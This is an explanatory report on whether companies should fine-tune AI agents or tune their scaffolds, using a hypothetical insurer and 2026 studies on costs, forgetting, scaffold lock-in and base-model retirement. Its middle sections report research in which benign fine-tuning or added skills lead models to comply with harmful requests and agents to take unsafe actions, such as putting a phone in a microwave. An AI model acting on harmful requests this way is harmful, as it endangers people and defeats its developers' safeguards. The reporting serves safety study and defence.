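Choosing a small model still requires careful testing. One model sorted 83% of requests correctly, but when the requested device didn't exist, it sent a command to a real device 87% of the time. Another gave the same empty answer to every device request, so it got all the impossible requests right and all the other device requests wrong.

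Fine-tuning becomes worth considering when every small model fails a call that the agent makes often. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) measured how many labelled examples fine-tuning can take for models that choose from a list of options and give each one a probability. Depending on the dataset, an open-weight model needed between 250 and 8,000 examples to match a model that customers can only rent. On LIAR2, a fact-checking dataset, no amount they tried was enough, because the input lacked the information needed to answer. If a reviewer's label costs the insurer $5, the examples would cost between $1,250 and $40,000. The insurer could use past decisions for free, but would have to remove the outdated and mistaken ones.

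### Domains far from web text

Models learn mostly from web text, and some domains look very different from it. Formal proofs and musical notation are extreme cases, but a company's archive may be closer to them than to a news site. If so, fine-tuning has to change the model a great deal, and with a small archive the model starts memorising the documents before it has learned the domain well.

Another option is to mix the archive into the model's original training, where the general text around it discourages memorising. Researchers tried this with one-billion-parameter models, making domain text 1% to 5% of the training material and repeating it many times. After the usual fine-tuning, these models predicted new domain text slightly better than models trained on domain text only during fine-tuning. The gain was 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, the domain closest to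 web text. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with the early exposure also beat a three-billion-parameter model without it.

Training a smaller model from scratch costs more than fine-tuning an existing larger one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. In those experiments, the savings covered the extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. If each of its 24,000 daily calls used 10,000 tokens, the insurer would take more than 11 years to use that many.

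Most companies instead continue the pretraining of an open-weight model. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, first tried commercial models and simple LoRA training. It then trained an open-weight model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, followed by several more stages. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports from an interview with the company's technology chief that the final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The model handles 5% to 10% of the model work in the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large document collections.

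Few companies would need to spend that much, but the example shows that the cost of a training run is a poor guide to the total cost of a trained model. Atreja and colleagues report that training a small model for one task takes 10 to 30 minutes, and that most of the work is choosing examples, diagnosing failures and checking that a new version hasn't lost old abilities.

### When training pays for itself

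Training has a large fixed cost and may make each case cheaper. The number of cases needed to recover the cost is:

cases needed = fixed training cost ÷ saving per case

The saving has to include mistakes as well as running costs:

saving per case = (old running cost − new running cost) − (new error rate − old error rate) × cost of an error

Suppose the insurer spends $120,000 on examples, staff, computing and testing, and the trained model saves $0.35 a case. The insurer would recover the money after about 343,000 cases, or 171 days at 2,000 cases a day. The table shows how the result changes with the error rate if each error costs $20 in staff time and appeals.

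| Trained model's error rate | Saving per case | Days to recover $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point lower | $0.55 | 109 |
| The same | $0.35 | 171 |
| One point higher | $0.15 | 400 |
| 1.75 points higher | $0 | never |

The cost of an error matters just as much. If the trained model makes one more error per 100 cases and each error costs $35, the extra errors cancel the saving. A wrongly refused operation could easily cost more than that, even without counting the harm to the patient.

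Fine-tuning should be compared with the cheapest scaffolded agent that does the job well enough. If the insurer could save $0.25 a case by moving simple calls to a small model without fine-tuning, fine-tuning would save only another $0.10. Recovering $120,000 would then take 1.2 million cases, or 600 days. A new base model might also come out before then, and the insurer would have to pay for some of the training again to benefit from it.

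The running cost depends on volume too. PayPal's model runs on a graphics processor that costs $134 a day. At 10,000 transcripts a day, that is $0.013 per transcript, while the hosted models in the paper's comparison cost $0.025 to $0.055. At 2,000 a day, the same processor would cost $0.067 per transcript, more than any of the hosted models. A smaller company might pay less with a provider that serves many customers' adapters from one machine and charges by use.

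Buying hardware can pay off quickly for a company that uses it heavily. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that running a small open-weight model on a $2,000 graphics card would pay for itself in 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which of five commercial models it replaced. But this estimate compares only the bills. The small model performed up to 16% worse, and its extra mistakes could cost more than the company saves.

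The insurer therefore needs a good estimate of the trained model's error rate before it can trust any payback date. Reliably distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 6% one takes about 8,000 cases per version, if each version is tested on its own sample. The insurer receives 8,000 requests in four days, so it could test both versions on live cases in just over a week, with reviewers checking the decisions, before switching over.

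## What fine-tuning breaks and how to combine it with a scaffold

By testing a trained model on live cases, the insurer can measure how often it decides ordinary requests wrongly. But training also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so it may cause damage that this test misses. A model that now writes better letters may call tools less reliably, refuse fewer improper requests, or fail when a developer moves it to another scaffold. The insurer can limit this damage by choosing training examples carefully and by changing the scaffold and the weights in a sensible order.

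### Forgotten abilities

Training a model on one kind of task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning on tool calls lowered the average score on three general benchmarks from 81.1 to 74.8, and training on medical questions lowered it from 86.1 to 81.3. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger average loss of 33.2 points. Such losses matter most when one request needs both old and new abilities. In one of that paper's benchmarks, the model must solve a mathematics problem under an extra condition, such as using only lowercase letters, and a model that has learned the mathematics but forgotten how to follow such conditions gets no credit.

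Fine-tuning can weaken general abilities that agents depend on, such as keeping to an output format and using tools. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models forgot after training on legal text. Llama models became 9.2% worse at keeping to an output format, while Qwen and Gemma models lost little. Tool use mostly survived, but it fell by 7.2% in the Llama models, mainly because they failed at the multi-turn tool calls that agents rely on. Larger models did not consistently forget less.

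Heavy fine-tuning can remove an ability almost completely. Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes strong proofs in Lean, is the open-weight model Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scores 89.4% on a standard test of tool calling, while Goedel-Prover-V2 scores close to zero, even when its instructions tell it to use tools. A scaffold therefore can't give such a model a search engine or a database.

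The training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Chung and colleagues trained the specialised model further on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, and its score on the general test rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples involved ordinary software functions. On one mathematics benchmark, it also solved 25.8% of the problems within 32 attempts, up from 21.5%, because it could look up theorems it couldn't recall. On another, its score fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

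The 100 examples took a lot of work to produce, because no available model could both search and write good proofs. The team had Qwen3-32B do the searching and the specialised model write the proofs, then kept only examples with a valid proof that used a search result. About 18,000 passed, and the 100 came from the best of them. Blending the two models' weights would have been easier, but the proofs got worse as tool use came back. The insurer could probably avoid the problem by training on complete runs, including tool calls, instead of on requests paired with finished letters.

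### Weakened refusals

Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo some of that training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can happen even when the customer means no harm and the training data are harmless, though harmful data do more damage. Later experiments found that the size of the effect depends on the data and the model.

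Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the increases came from training on collections of general requests and answers. With small LoRA adapters, one such collection weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, and two others did so in 18 and 15 of 21. Training on school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on school mathematics.

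Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general requests, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on them. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a company that tests one training run can't assume the next will be as safe.

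The trained models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to separate the two using each original model's activations, then applied it to the trained versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 trained versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved furthest in the models that refused least. This is plausibly because supervised training teaches a model how to begin its answers, and every answer in ordinary instruction data begins by doing what the user asked.

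These findings are fairly reassuring for the insurer, whose requests and decisions are closer to exam questions than to general conversation. A smaller study of domain data had similar results. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three models of one to three billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance, in 216 runs. Two of the models refused most harmful requests before adaptation, and the share they did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Gemma 2, from 1.5% to 11.8% after training on healthcare. The third model, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before adaptation, so its share could not rise.

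Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions changed more, and in both directions. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 53% to 46% after healthcare training, while Llama 3.2's rose about two points after legal and financial training. Deliberately adding misleading statements to the training data made no consistent difference.

An earlier version of the study reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10%. The scoring program had missed refusals because it looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the trained model used curly ones. Paramkusham found the mistake and rescored every run. The program still counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so the figures are rough, but the corrected ones are much more believable.

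None of the three remedies he tried made the two safer models refuse more. One of them, which mixed supposedly safe answers into the training data, increased the share of unrefused harmful requests by an average of 9.6 percentage points. In one set-up, three runs that differed only in random seed failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests. The added answers came from a public collection in which most of the preferred replies are helpful answers instead of refusals, so they probably taught compliance, as general instruction data did in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. A company that wants to preserve refusals needs to train on examples of refusing.

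### Agents that carry out harmful tasks

An agent that stops refusing harmful requests can act on them, not just write harmful text as a chatbot would. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of using websites or writing and running code. The table shows three of their results before and after training.

| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
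|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, websites | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |

Some of the increase in harm comes from greater competence, since a model that can't operate a website can't misuse it. GPT-4o mini refused nearly as often after training as before, so its increase probably came from failing less often at what it attempted. But the other two models refused much less often after training. These models are old and mostly small, and refusal rates were low even before training, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

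Hahm and colleagues partly fixed the problem through the scaffold. All of Llama's refusals on the website test had begun with "I cannot", so they forced the trained model to begin every response with "I can't". It then refused every harmful task but completed only 10% of the ordinary ones, down from 22%. Next, they had a model propose many opening sentences and kept the one that best balanced refusals against completed work. These openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on websites and 44.6% in code, and reduced ordinary task success by only 1.8%. This fits the finding that training changes the model just before its answer begins, because the fixed opening replaces the text the model would otherwise generate at that point.

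Specialising an agent with text alone carries a similar risk. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models harmless skills without changing their weights. Across three benchmarks, the skills raised both the success rate on ordinary tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, each by an average of 10.3 points. In one household simulation, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone. With a general guide to using the kitchen, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

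Skills written by experts had the same effect as skills drawn from earlier runs. The content of a skill mattered more than its presence. Agents took unsafe actions on 53% of harmful requests when the skills matched the request, 43% when the researchers picked skills at random, and 39% when the extra text was unrelated to any task. So what makes a skill useful also helps with harmful work. Of the 50 runs that became unsafe, 24 never completed the harmful task, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have missed them.

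Checking each tool call before it ran cut the share of unsafe runs by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the agents kept some of their gains on ordinary tasks. The skills had raised the share of unsafe runs by less than that. The insurer should therefore not rely on a model's willingness to refuse, whether it has trained the model or given it skills. A program that blocks access to other patients' records works the same way in either case.

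### A trained model in an unfamiliar scaffold

Fine-tuning can also tie a model to the scaffold in which its training examples were made. The open-weight models that do best at repairing software mostly learned from trajectories recorded in OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built a program that translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so that they could run the same models in several scaffolds. They tested four fine-tuned models and the two models they were fine-tuned from on 500 software-repair tasks.

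| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that it hadn't trained in. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned models, compared with 21 and 14 for the untrained ones. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the divergence. Nex-N1, whose training data mixed several formats, kept its performance in Claude Code but not in the other two scaffolds.

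Comparing the drops in percentage points exaggerates the contrast, because a model that starts at 50% can lose more points than one that starts lower. As a share of its best score, untrained Qwen3-32B lost 72% in its worst scaffold, which is within the 51% to 84% range for the four fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from their developers, who may have used more favourable settings.

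The lead over the untrained model is more informative for deciding whether to train. The fine-tuned models kept a lead in 15 of 16 cases, but its size varied greatly. Nebius led by 24.5 points in OpenHands and by 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. SWE-Lego did ten points worse than the untrained model in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't read SWE-Lego's tool-call format. Two models also failed outright in Claude Code until the researchers extended the models' context length.

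Formats and length limits are easy to diagnose, but scaffolds also differ in how they divide up the work. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning stage, OpenHands spreads planning over the run, and mini-swe-agent has none. Thangarajah and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model learns its scaffold's way of planning and struggles without it. To test whether planning matters, they ran one model in Claude Code without fine-tuning it and varied only the plan. The model solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

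They then trained that model on 576 successful Claude Code runs in which another model had first written a plan and then followed it. Without a plan at test time, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. When the model wrote its own plans both before and after this training, the gains were 7.6, 2.0 and 5.2 points. Training on explicit plans didn't lower scores in the unfamiliar scaffolds, but the gains were largest in Claude Code, where the examples came from, and those in OpenCode are small enough to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of planning from the effects of tool formats and other differences between scaffolds.

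The kind of training matters too. *CoTrace* (2026) compared an untrained coding model with a supervised version and a version trained by reinforcement learning. In mini-swe-agent, which was unlike any of the scaffolds tuned for these models, they solved 34.7%, 24.7% and 36.7% of tasks respectively. In a scaffold tuned for each model, they solved 37.3%, 35.0% and 41.0%. The supervised model did worse than the untrained one in both settings. In mini-swe-agent, it often stopped without submitting any change to the code, and a tuned scaffold reduced such runs from 155 to 64.

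Developers can also train a model in several scaffolds at once. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) did this with four, but the choice of scaffold still mattered more than the training method. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.13 points on average, while the versions of the model differed by 0.91. An insurer that expects to change its scaffold should rerun its tests in the new one before assuming the trained model will keep its advantage.

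### Tuning the scaffold first, then training

The insurer might avoid this problem by tuning a scaffold for its model and then training the model inside it. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, tried this at Salesforce on seven kinds of office and software work. They used Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and kept a set of test tasks out of both the tuning and the training.

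A search similar to GEPA tuned the scaffold, with a budget of $20 per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the changes, which could affect the prompt, tools and checks. For payroll auditing, the new scaffold spelled out how to average hours per employee and how to apply the overtime policy. For stock alerts, it added a tool that lists the whole catalogue and required the agent to process every item that was running low.

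The team then used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a teacher because it worked well in the scaffold they had tuned for the smaller model, scoring 93.6% compared with 84.4% in the plain one. They trained a LoRA adapter on Gemini's successful runs and some of Qwen's own. The table shows success rates on the test tasks, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a different kind of training that the team tried afterwards.

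| Task | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Tuned, then trained on Gemini's runs | Tuned, then trained on corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll auditing | 13.9% | 81.7% | 51.9% | 81.3% |
| Budget approval | 67.5% | 87.6% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Stock alerts | 16.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 78.9% |
| Finding sensor faults | 0.6% | 89.4% | 85.2% | 91.1% |
| Browser automation | 38.4% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 98.5% |
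| Website management | 0.0% | 43.3% | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Code restructuring | 67.2% | 70.0% | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| Average | 29.2% | 78.0% | 63.1% | 79.7% |

Tuning the scaffold raised the average by 48.8 points, partly because the plain scaffold was very bare. For instance, it had no tool for submitting an answer in the website tasks, and the model solved none of them. A competent developer would have started from something better. Still, a very cheap search brought a small model close to Gemini's score in the plain scaffold.

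Training on Gemini's runs then lowered the score on all seven tasks, by 14.9 points on average. The same kind of training with the plain scaffold had raised the average from 29.2% to 35.5%, so Gemini's runs weren't bad examples. The team repeated the experiment on the website tasks with Gemma 4, a model from another family. Its score rose from 46.7% to 55.6% with a tuned scaffold, then fell to 41.1% after training.

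### Why copying a stronger model backfired

The trained model still used the scaffold. It used the scaffold's written method for multi-step calculations in 76% of its runs, compared with 31% for the untrained model. The researchers had a language model classify the runs that scored zero by cause of failure. Planning defects, such as leaving out an essential subtask or repeating steps without making progress, rose from 1.1% of these runs to 14.6%.

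One payroll audit shows how this happens. The tuned scaffold included instructions to do the calculation, print the result, check the columns against the request once, and finish. The untrained model followed this routine in 14 to 20 steps and succeeded in all three attempts. The trained model also wrote a correct file, but it then displayed the same data 29 times and reread the task about 20 times. After 78 steps it still hadn't submitted its answer, so it scored zero.

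Yu and colleagues explain that the search had fitted the scaffold to the smaller model's step-by-step habits. Training on Gemini's runs replaced those habits with Gemini's way of planning, which the smaller model could imitate but not carry out. In the plain scaffold, planning defects rose almost as much, from 0.9% to 11.5% of failures. But nobody had fitted that scaffold to the model's habits, so the model lost little when they changed and gained from what it learned about the tasks.

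The explanation is convincing for the payroll case but covers only part of the drop. Going by the average success rates, planning defects rose from almost none to about 5 in every 100 runs, which accounts for roughly a third of the drop. Failures that the researchers attribute to missing knowledge fell slightly from 46.2% to 44.5% of all failures, but rose from about 10 to 16 in every 100 runs. The trained model made more mistakes of this kind even though it used the calculation method more often. Disrupted plans may also lead to errors that look like missing knowledge, but the study doesn't test that.

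### Correcting one step at a time

The team's remedy preserves the smaller model's habits. An automated agent goes through the model's failed runs and finds the turn where each went wrong. Gemini rewrites only that turn, as one sentence of strategy and a corrected tool call, and a judge picks the best of three versions. The training set had about 400 of these corrected runs, plus about 50 in which the model had succeeded by itself. Training took less than an hour.

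Training on a run with one corrected turn probably does less damage than training on a run by Gemini because, in supervised training, tokens to which the model already assigns high probability barely change its weights. The model wrote the rest of the corrected run itself, so most of the change comes from the corrected turn. A run by Gemini is in an unfamiliar style throughout, and every turn moves the model towards that style.

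Earlier research had also started from the weaker model's own runs. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the weaker model begins a task and a stronger one takes over at a random turn and finishes it. A model trained only on expert runs doesn't learn what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. If the insurer's agent tends to open the wrong policy, it needs examples of noticing the mistake, which an expert's runs may not contain.

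With one-turn corrections, planning defects stayed at 1.8% of failures and the average rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. This 1.7-point gain could easily be chance, since the standard errors of the two averages are 0.97 and 0.67 points. The researchers also trained adapters of two sizes and reported the better scores, which makes a small gain more likely to appear. Even if the gain is real, it closes only about a ninth of the gap between the small model and Gemini in the same scaffold.

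The study is strong evidence that training can spoil a tuned scaffold, but only weak evidence that it adds much to one. A 1.7-point gain would give the insurer 34 more correct cases a day, but the insurer would have to maintain a trained model to get them. It might do better to send the hardest cases to a larger model.

### Updating instructions and weights together

In the Salesforce study, the weights changed once, after the scaffold was finished. The two can also take turns. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternate GEPA with reinforcement learning:

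1. GEPA improves the instructions for the current version of the model and returns four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
2. The model attempts each training problem eight times, with the attempts split equally among the prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning compares all the attempts at a problem, whichever prompt they used, and adjusts the weights. It makes six such updates.
4. GEPA starts again from the existing prompts and adapts them to the changed model.

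They compared this order of work with others on Qwen3 8B. The two tasks were predicting what a program does with its data and checking hard factual claims that need several pieces of evidence.

| Method | Predicting program results | Checking hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompt optimisation only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
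| Prompt optimisation, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Both in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Optimising the prompt before reinforcement learning gave an early gain but didn't improve the final result, because training eventually taught the model the same things. Giving GEPA a much larger budget before training didn't help either. Optimising the prompt after training did somewhat better. In a separate test on 221 claims, reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4%, optimising the prompt afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and alternating the two reached 21.2%. The last two results differ by about four claims, so it is uncertain whether alternating is better than training first.

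The alternating method also changes the weights less, because the instructions hold some of what the model needs to know. By one measure, the model's outputs drifted up to 70% less from the original model's at the same accuracy. The model was also better able to learn another task afterwards. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model given ordinary training on the claims task stayed near 0%. When the mathematics training used the alternating method instead, the model learned the claims task almost as well as a fresh model. This would matter to an insurer that retrains the same model for each new line of business.

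The extra prompt searches increase attempts per update by 18% to 48%. But the alternating method needed fewer updates, so it matched reinforcement learning's best score with 16% to 51% fewer attempts in total. With short cycles, each update took twice as long on the program task. Tiwari and colleagues changed only prompts, not tools or control code, and they report average success, not pass^k.

Alternating also makes the weights depend on the instructions. With its own prompts, the jointly trained model scored 21.2% on the claims test. With a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model, it scored 17.9%, and with the original prompt only 11.6%, well below what reinforcement learning alone achieved. The insurer could therefore lose much of the benefit by rewriting the instructions without retesting the model.

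Other groups have extended the idea to the whole scaffold. *Co-Harness* (2026) alternates between improving the scaffold and training the model on its own successful runs in that scaffold, on the theory that a better scaffold produces cleaner examples and a stronger model reveals new faults in the scaffold. *VACE* (2026) also alternates, and keeps a scaffold change only if it passes a validation test. *WHALE* (2026) found that alternating small updates to the weights and the scaffold gave higher accuracy in fewer runs than fully training the weights before tuning the scaffold. It also found that the bottleneck varies by task. On search questions, tuning the scaffold matched training's best result in far fewer runs, but on mathematics it helped only after the weights had improved.

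### Which to change first

Salesforce's training harmed a tuned scaffold, while Tiwari and colleagues trained a model under an optimised prompt without harm. The most likely reason is that the training examples came from different sources. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, made with the instructions it will have in use, so it strengthens habits that already work with those instructions. Salesforce avoided the harm once it also trained on the model's own runs. This explanation is an inference because the two studies used different models and tasks, but *CoTrace* also found that reinforcement learning remained effective in both scaffolds while supervised training did not.

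The insurer should start with the scaffold. In the Salesforce study, it produced nearly all of the improvement, and a company that stops there has no trained model to maintain. Good instructions also make later training possible on tasks that the model can't yet do. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle that it almost never solved at first. Reinforcement learning alone made no progress for about 250 updates, but with prompts that GEPA kept improving, the model started to succeed after about 50.

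If the agent still makes errors that no change to the scaffold fixes, the insurer can train it on its own runs in that scaffold. Reviewers could mark the step where a case went wrong and write what the agent should have done, which is less work than demonstrating the whole case. The insurer should then retune the instructions, because the old ones may not be the best for the changed model. Several short rounds of training and retuning are probably better than one long one, though Salesforce reports only a single round and alternating the two gains a few points.

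From then on, the insurer has to treat the weights and the scaffold as one product. It can keep updating the policy documents the agent looks up, as long as the agent finds and reads them in the same way. But a new order of steps, a renamed tool or a rewritten prompt could undo some of the training, so each needs a full test with the trained model, including tool calls and improper requests as well as ordinary cases.

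## What happens when the base model is replaced

An organisation can choose when to rename a tool or rewrite a prompt, but it can't always choose when to change the base model. Providers release better or cheaper models every few months and withdraw old ones. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program between their applications and the model providers, so changing the model under a scaffolded agent can take one line of code. But the agent may then work worse, and a fine-tuned agent also loses its fine-tuning.

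### How a scaffold comes to fit one model

Developers often add instructions after seeing an agent make a mistake, so a long prompt partly reflects the mistakes of the model it was written for. The insurer's prompt might repeat the instruction to quote the policy clause in three places because the old model kept omitting it. A new model that never omits the clause might quote it three times in every letter. The prompt also lacks instructions to prevent mistakes that only the new model makes.

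Code can also suit one model better than another. The ToolGuard checks on airline bookings helped GPT-5.4 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tests can depend on a model's habits too, as Paramkusham found when his scoring program missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. If the insurer's tests accept only "criteria not met" as the reason for a denial, a model that writes "does not meet the criteria" will fail them, and staff will look for a nonexistent fault in the agent.

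Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, says in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". He adds that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Box now tests models and scaffolds together. A good scaffold can still work with a different model. For example, the one that Salesforce tuned for a small Qwen model also helped the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

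### Why trained weights can't move

A LoRA adapter is a set of changes to particular weights in one model. If the old model's matrices have 4,096 columns and the new model's have 5,120, the adapter doesn't fit. If the sizes do match, the new model's abilities will usually be arranged differently across its weights, so the same changes would alter the wrong things. An adapter may still work on a close relative, such as a later version trained from the same weights, but this has to be tested. Full fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the old model with altered weights, so there is no separate adapter to move.

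The company still keeps its examples, scoring program and test cases. Letters that the insurer's reviewers approved are still good examples for any model. Corrected runs are probably less useful, because they came from the old model, and training on another model's runs lowered scores at Salesforce. The insurer would probably have to start over by running the new model on its cases and having reviewers correct its failures.

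Retraining for each new base model adds a recurring cost to the earlier calculation, in which the insurer spent $120,000 on training and saved $0.35 a case. If the insurer can reuse half of that work, each retraining costs $60,000. At 2,000 cases a day, it saves $700 a day and needs 86 days to recover that cost. If it changes its base model every six months, retraining uses up nearly half of the savings.

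PayPal ran into this problem with an agent that helps shoppers choose products. In internal testing, PayPal switched the agent to a smaller, faster model. Fine-tuning the new model improved accuracy, but not enough. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, told VentureBeat that the company later decided to fine-tune less, because the work needs specialists and has to be repeated for every new model.

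### How much work a replacement takes

In an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. The respondents worked on AI for companies with at least 100 employees.

| Answer | Share of respondents whose company had replaced a model |
|---|---|
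| It took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model | 70% |
| It took more than a month (part of the 70%) | 36% |
| It took almost no extra effort | 13% |
| The new model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The sample is probably small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round of the same survey had 101 self-selected respondents. If October's was about as large, only about 47 people answered the follow-up questions, and the 70% could be off by 13 points either way. The survey also covers AI systems in general, not just agents, and the results don't separate fine-tuned systems from scaffolded ones. Companies that tested a new model and rejected it don't count as having replaced one, so the survey may make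 replacement look easier than it is.

Zapier found something similar when it surveyed companies about changing AI vendors. Of those that had tried, 42% reported a smooth transition, and for the other 58% the move failed or took much more effort than expected. Zapier sells software that it says makes such changes easier, so it has an interest in this result. Neither survey is strong evidence, but both suggest that a company should plan for weeks of work.

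### When the provider retires the model

A company that rents a model has to replace it when the owner withdraws it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. It will withdraw the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after that date. More than a third of the replacements in VentureBeat's survey took over a month, so two weeks' notice is too short for an agent that people rely on.

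When a provider retires a base model, it also retires the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and several older models. The replacements it recommends are general models without the customer's fine-tuning.

OpenAI is also ending the self-serve fine-tuning service that produced these models. It closed training to new customers on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose access to training on 6 January 2027. After that, they can still use their existing models but can't train them further. If the insurer had such a model and a policy changed in February 2027, it could correct the model's behaviour only through the scaffold.

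OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the change. A customer posted parts of OpenAI's email to customers on its forum, under the title *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Those parts give no reason either, and describe the change only as "winding down" the platform. The customer guessed that OpenAI might want to save money.

Other large providers have continued to sell fine-tuning. Microsoft's *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning* (16 April 2026) announced cheaper reinforcement learning on o4-mini from 13 regions of its Azure cloud and advised customers to start with that model. Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini from its own service in October, though the date on Azure may differ. AWS still sells fine-tuning, including for Amazon's own models, and Google let customers fine-tune Gemini models in 2025. Customers of all these services still depend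 on the model's owner to keep the base model running.

### What an open-weight base costs in capability

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can run them for as long as it has suitable computers. If it pays a host to run the model and the host drops that model, the company can move the same weights and adapters elsewhere, so nobody can force it to retrain by a certain date. But in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the organisations that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

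The drawback is that the strongest models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that merges many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

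The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. An insurer that could use only American models would therefore face a lag of about six months instead of three.

A single index may mislead over long periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so no fixed set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different years. This matters more for Raschka's comparisons with 2024 than for measuring the gap today.

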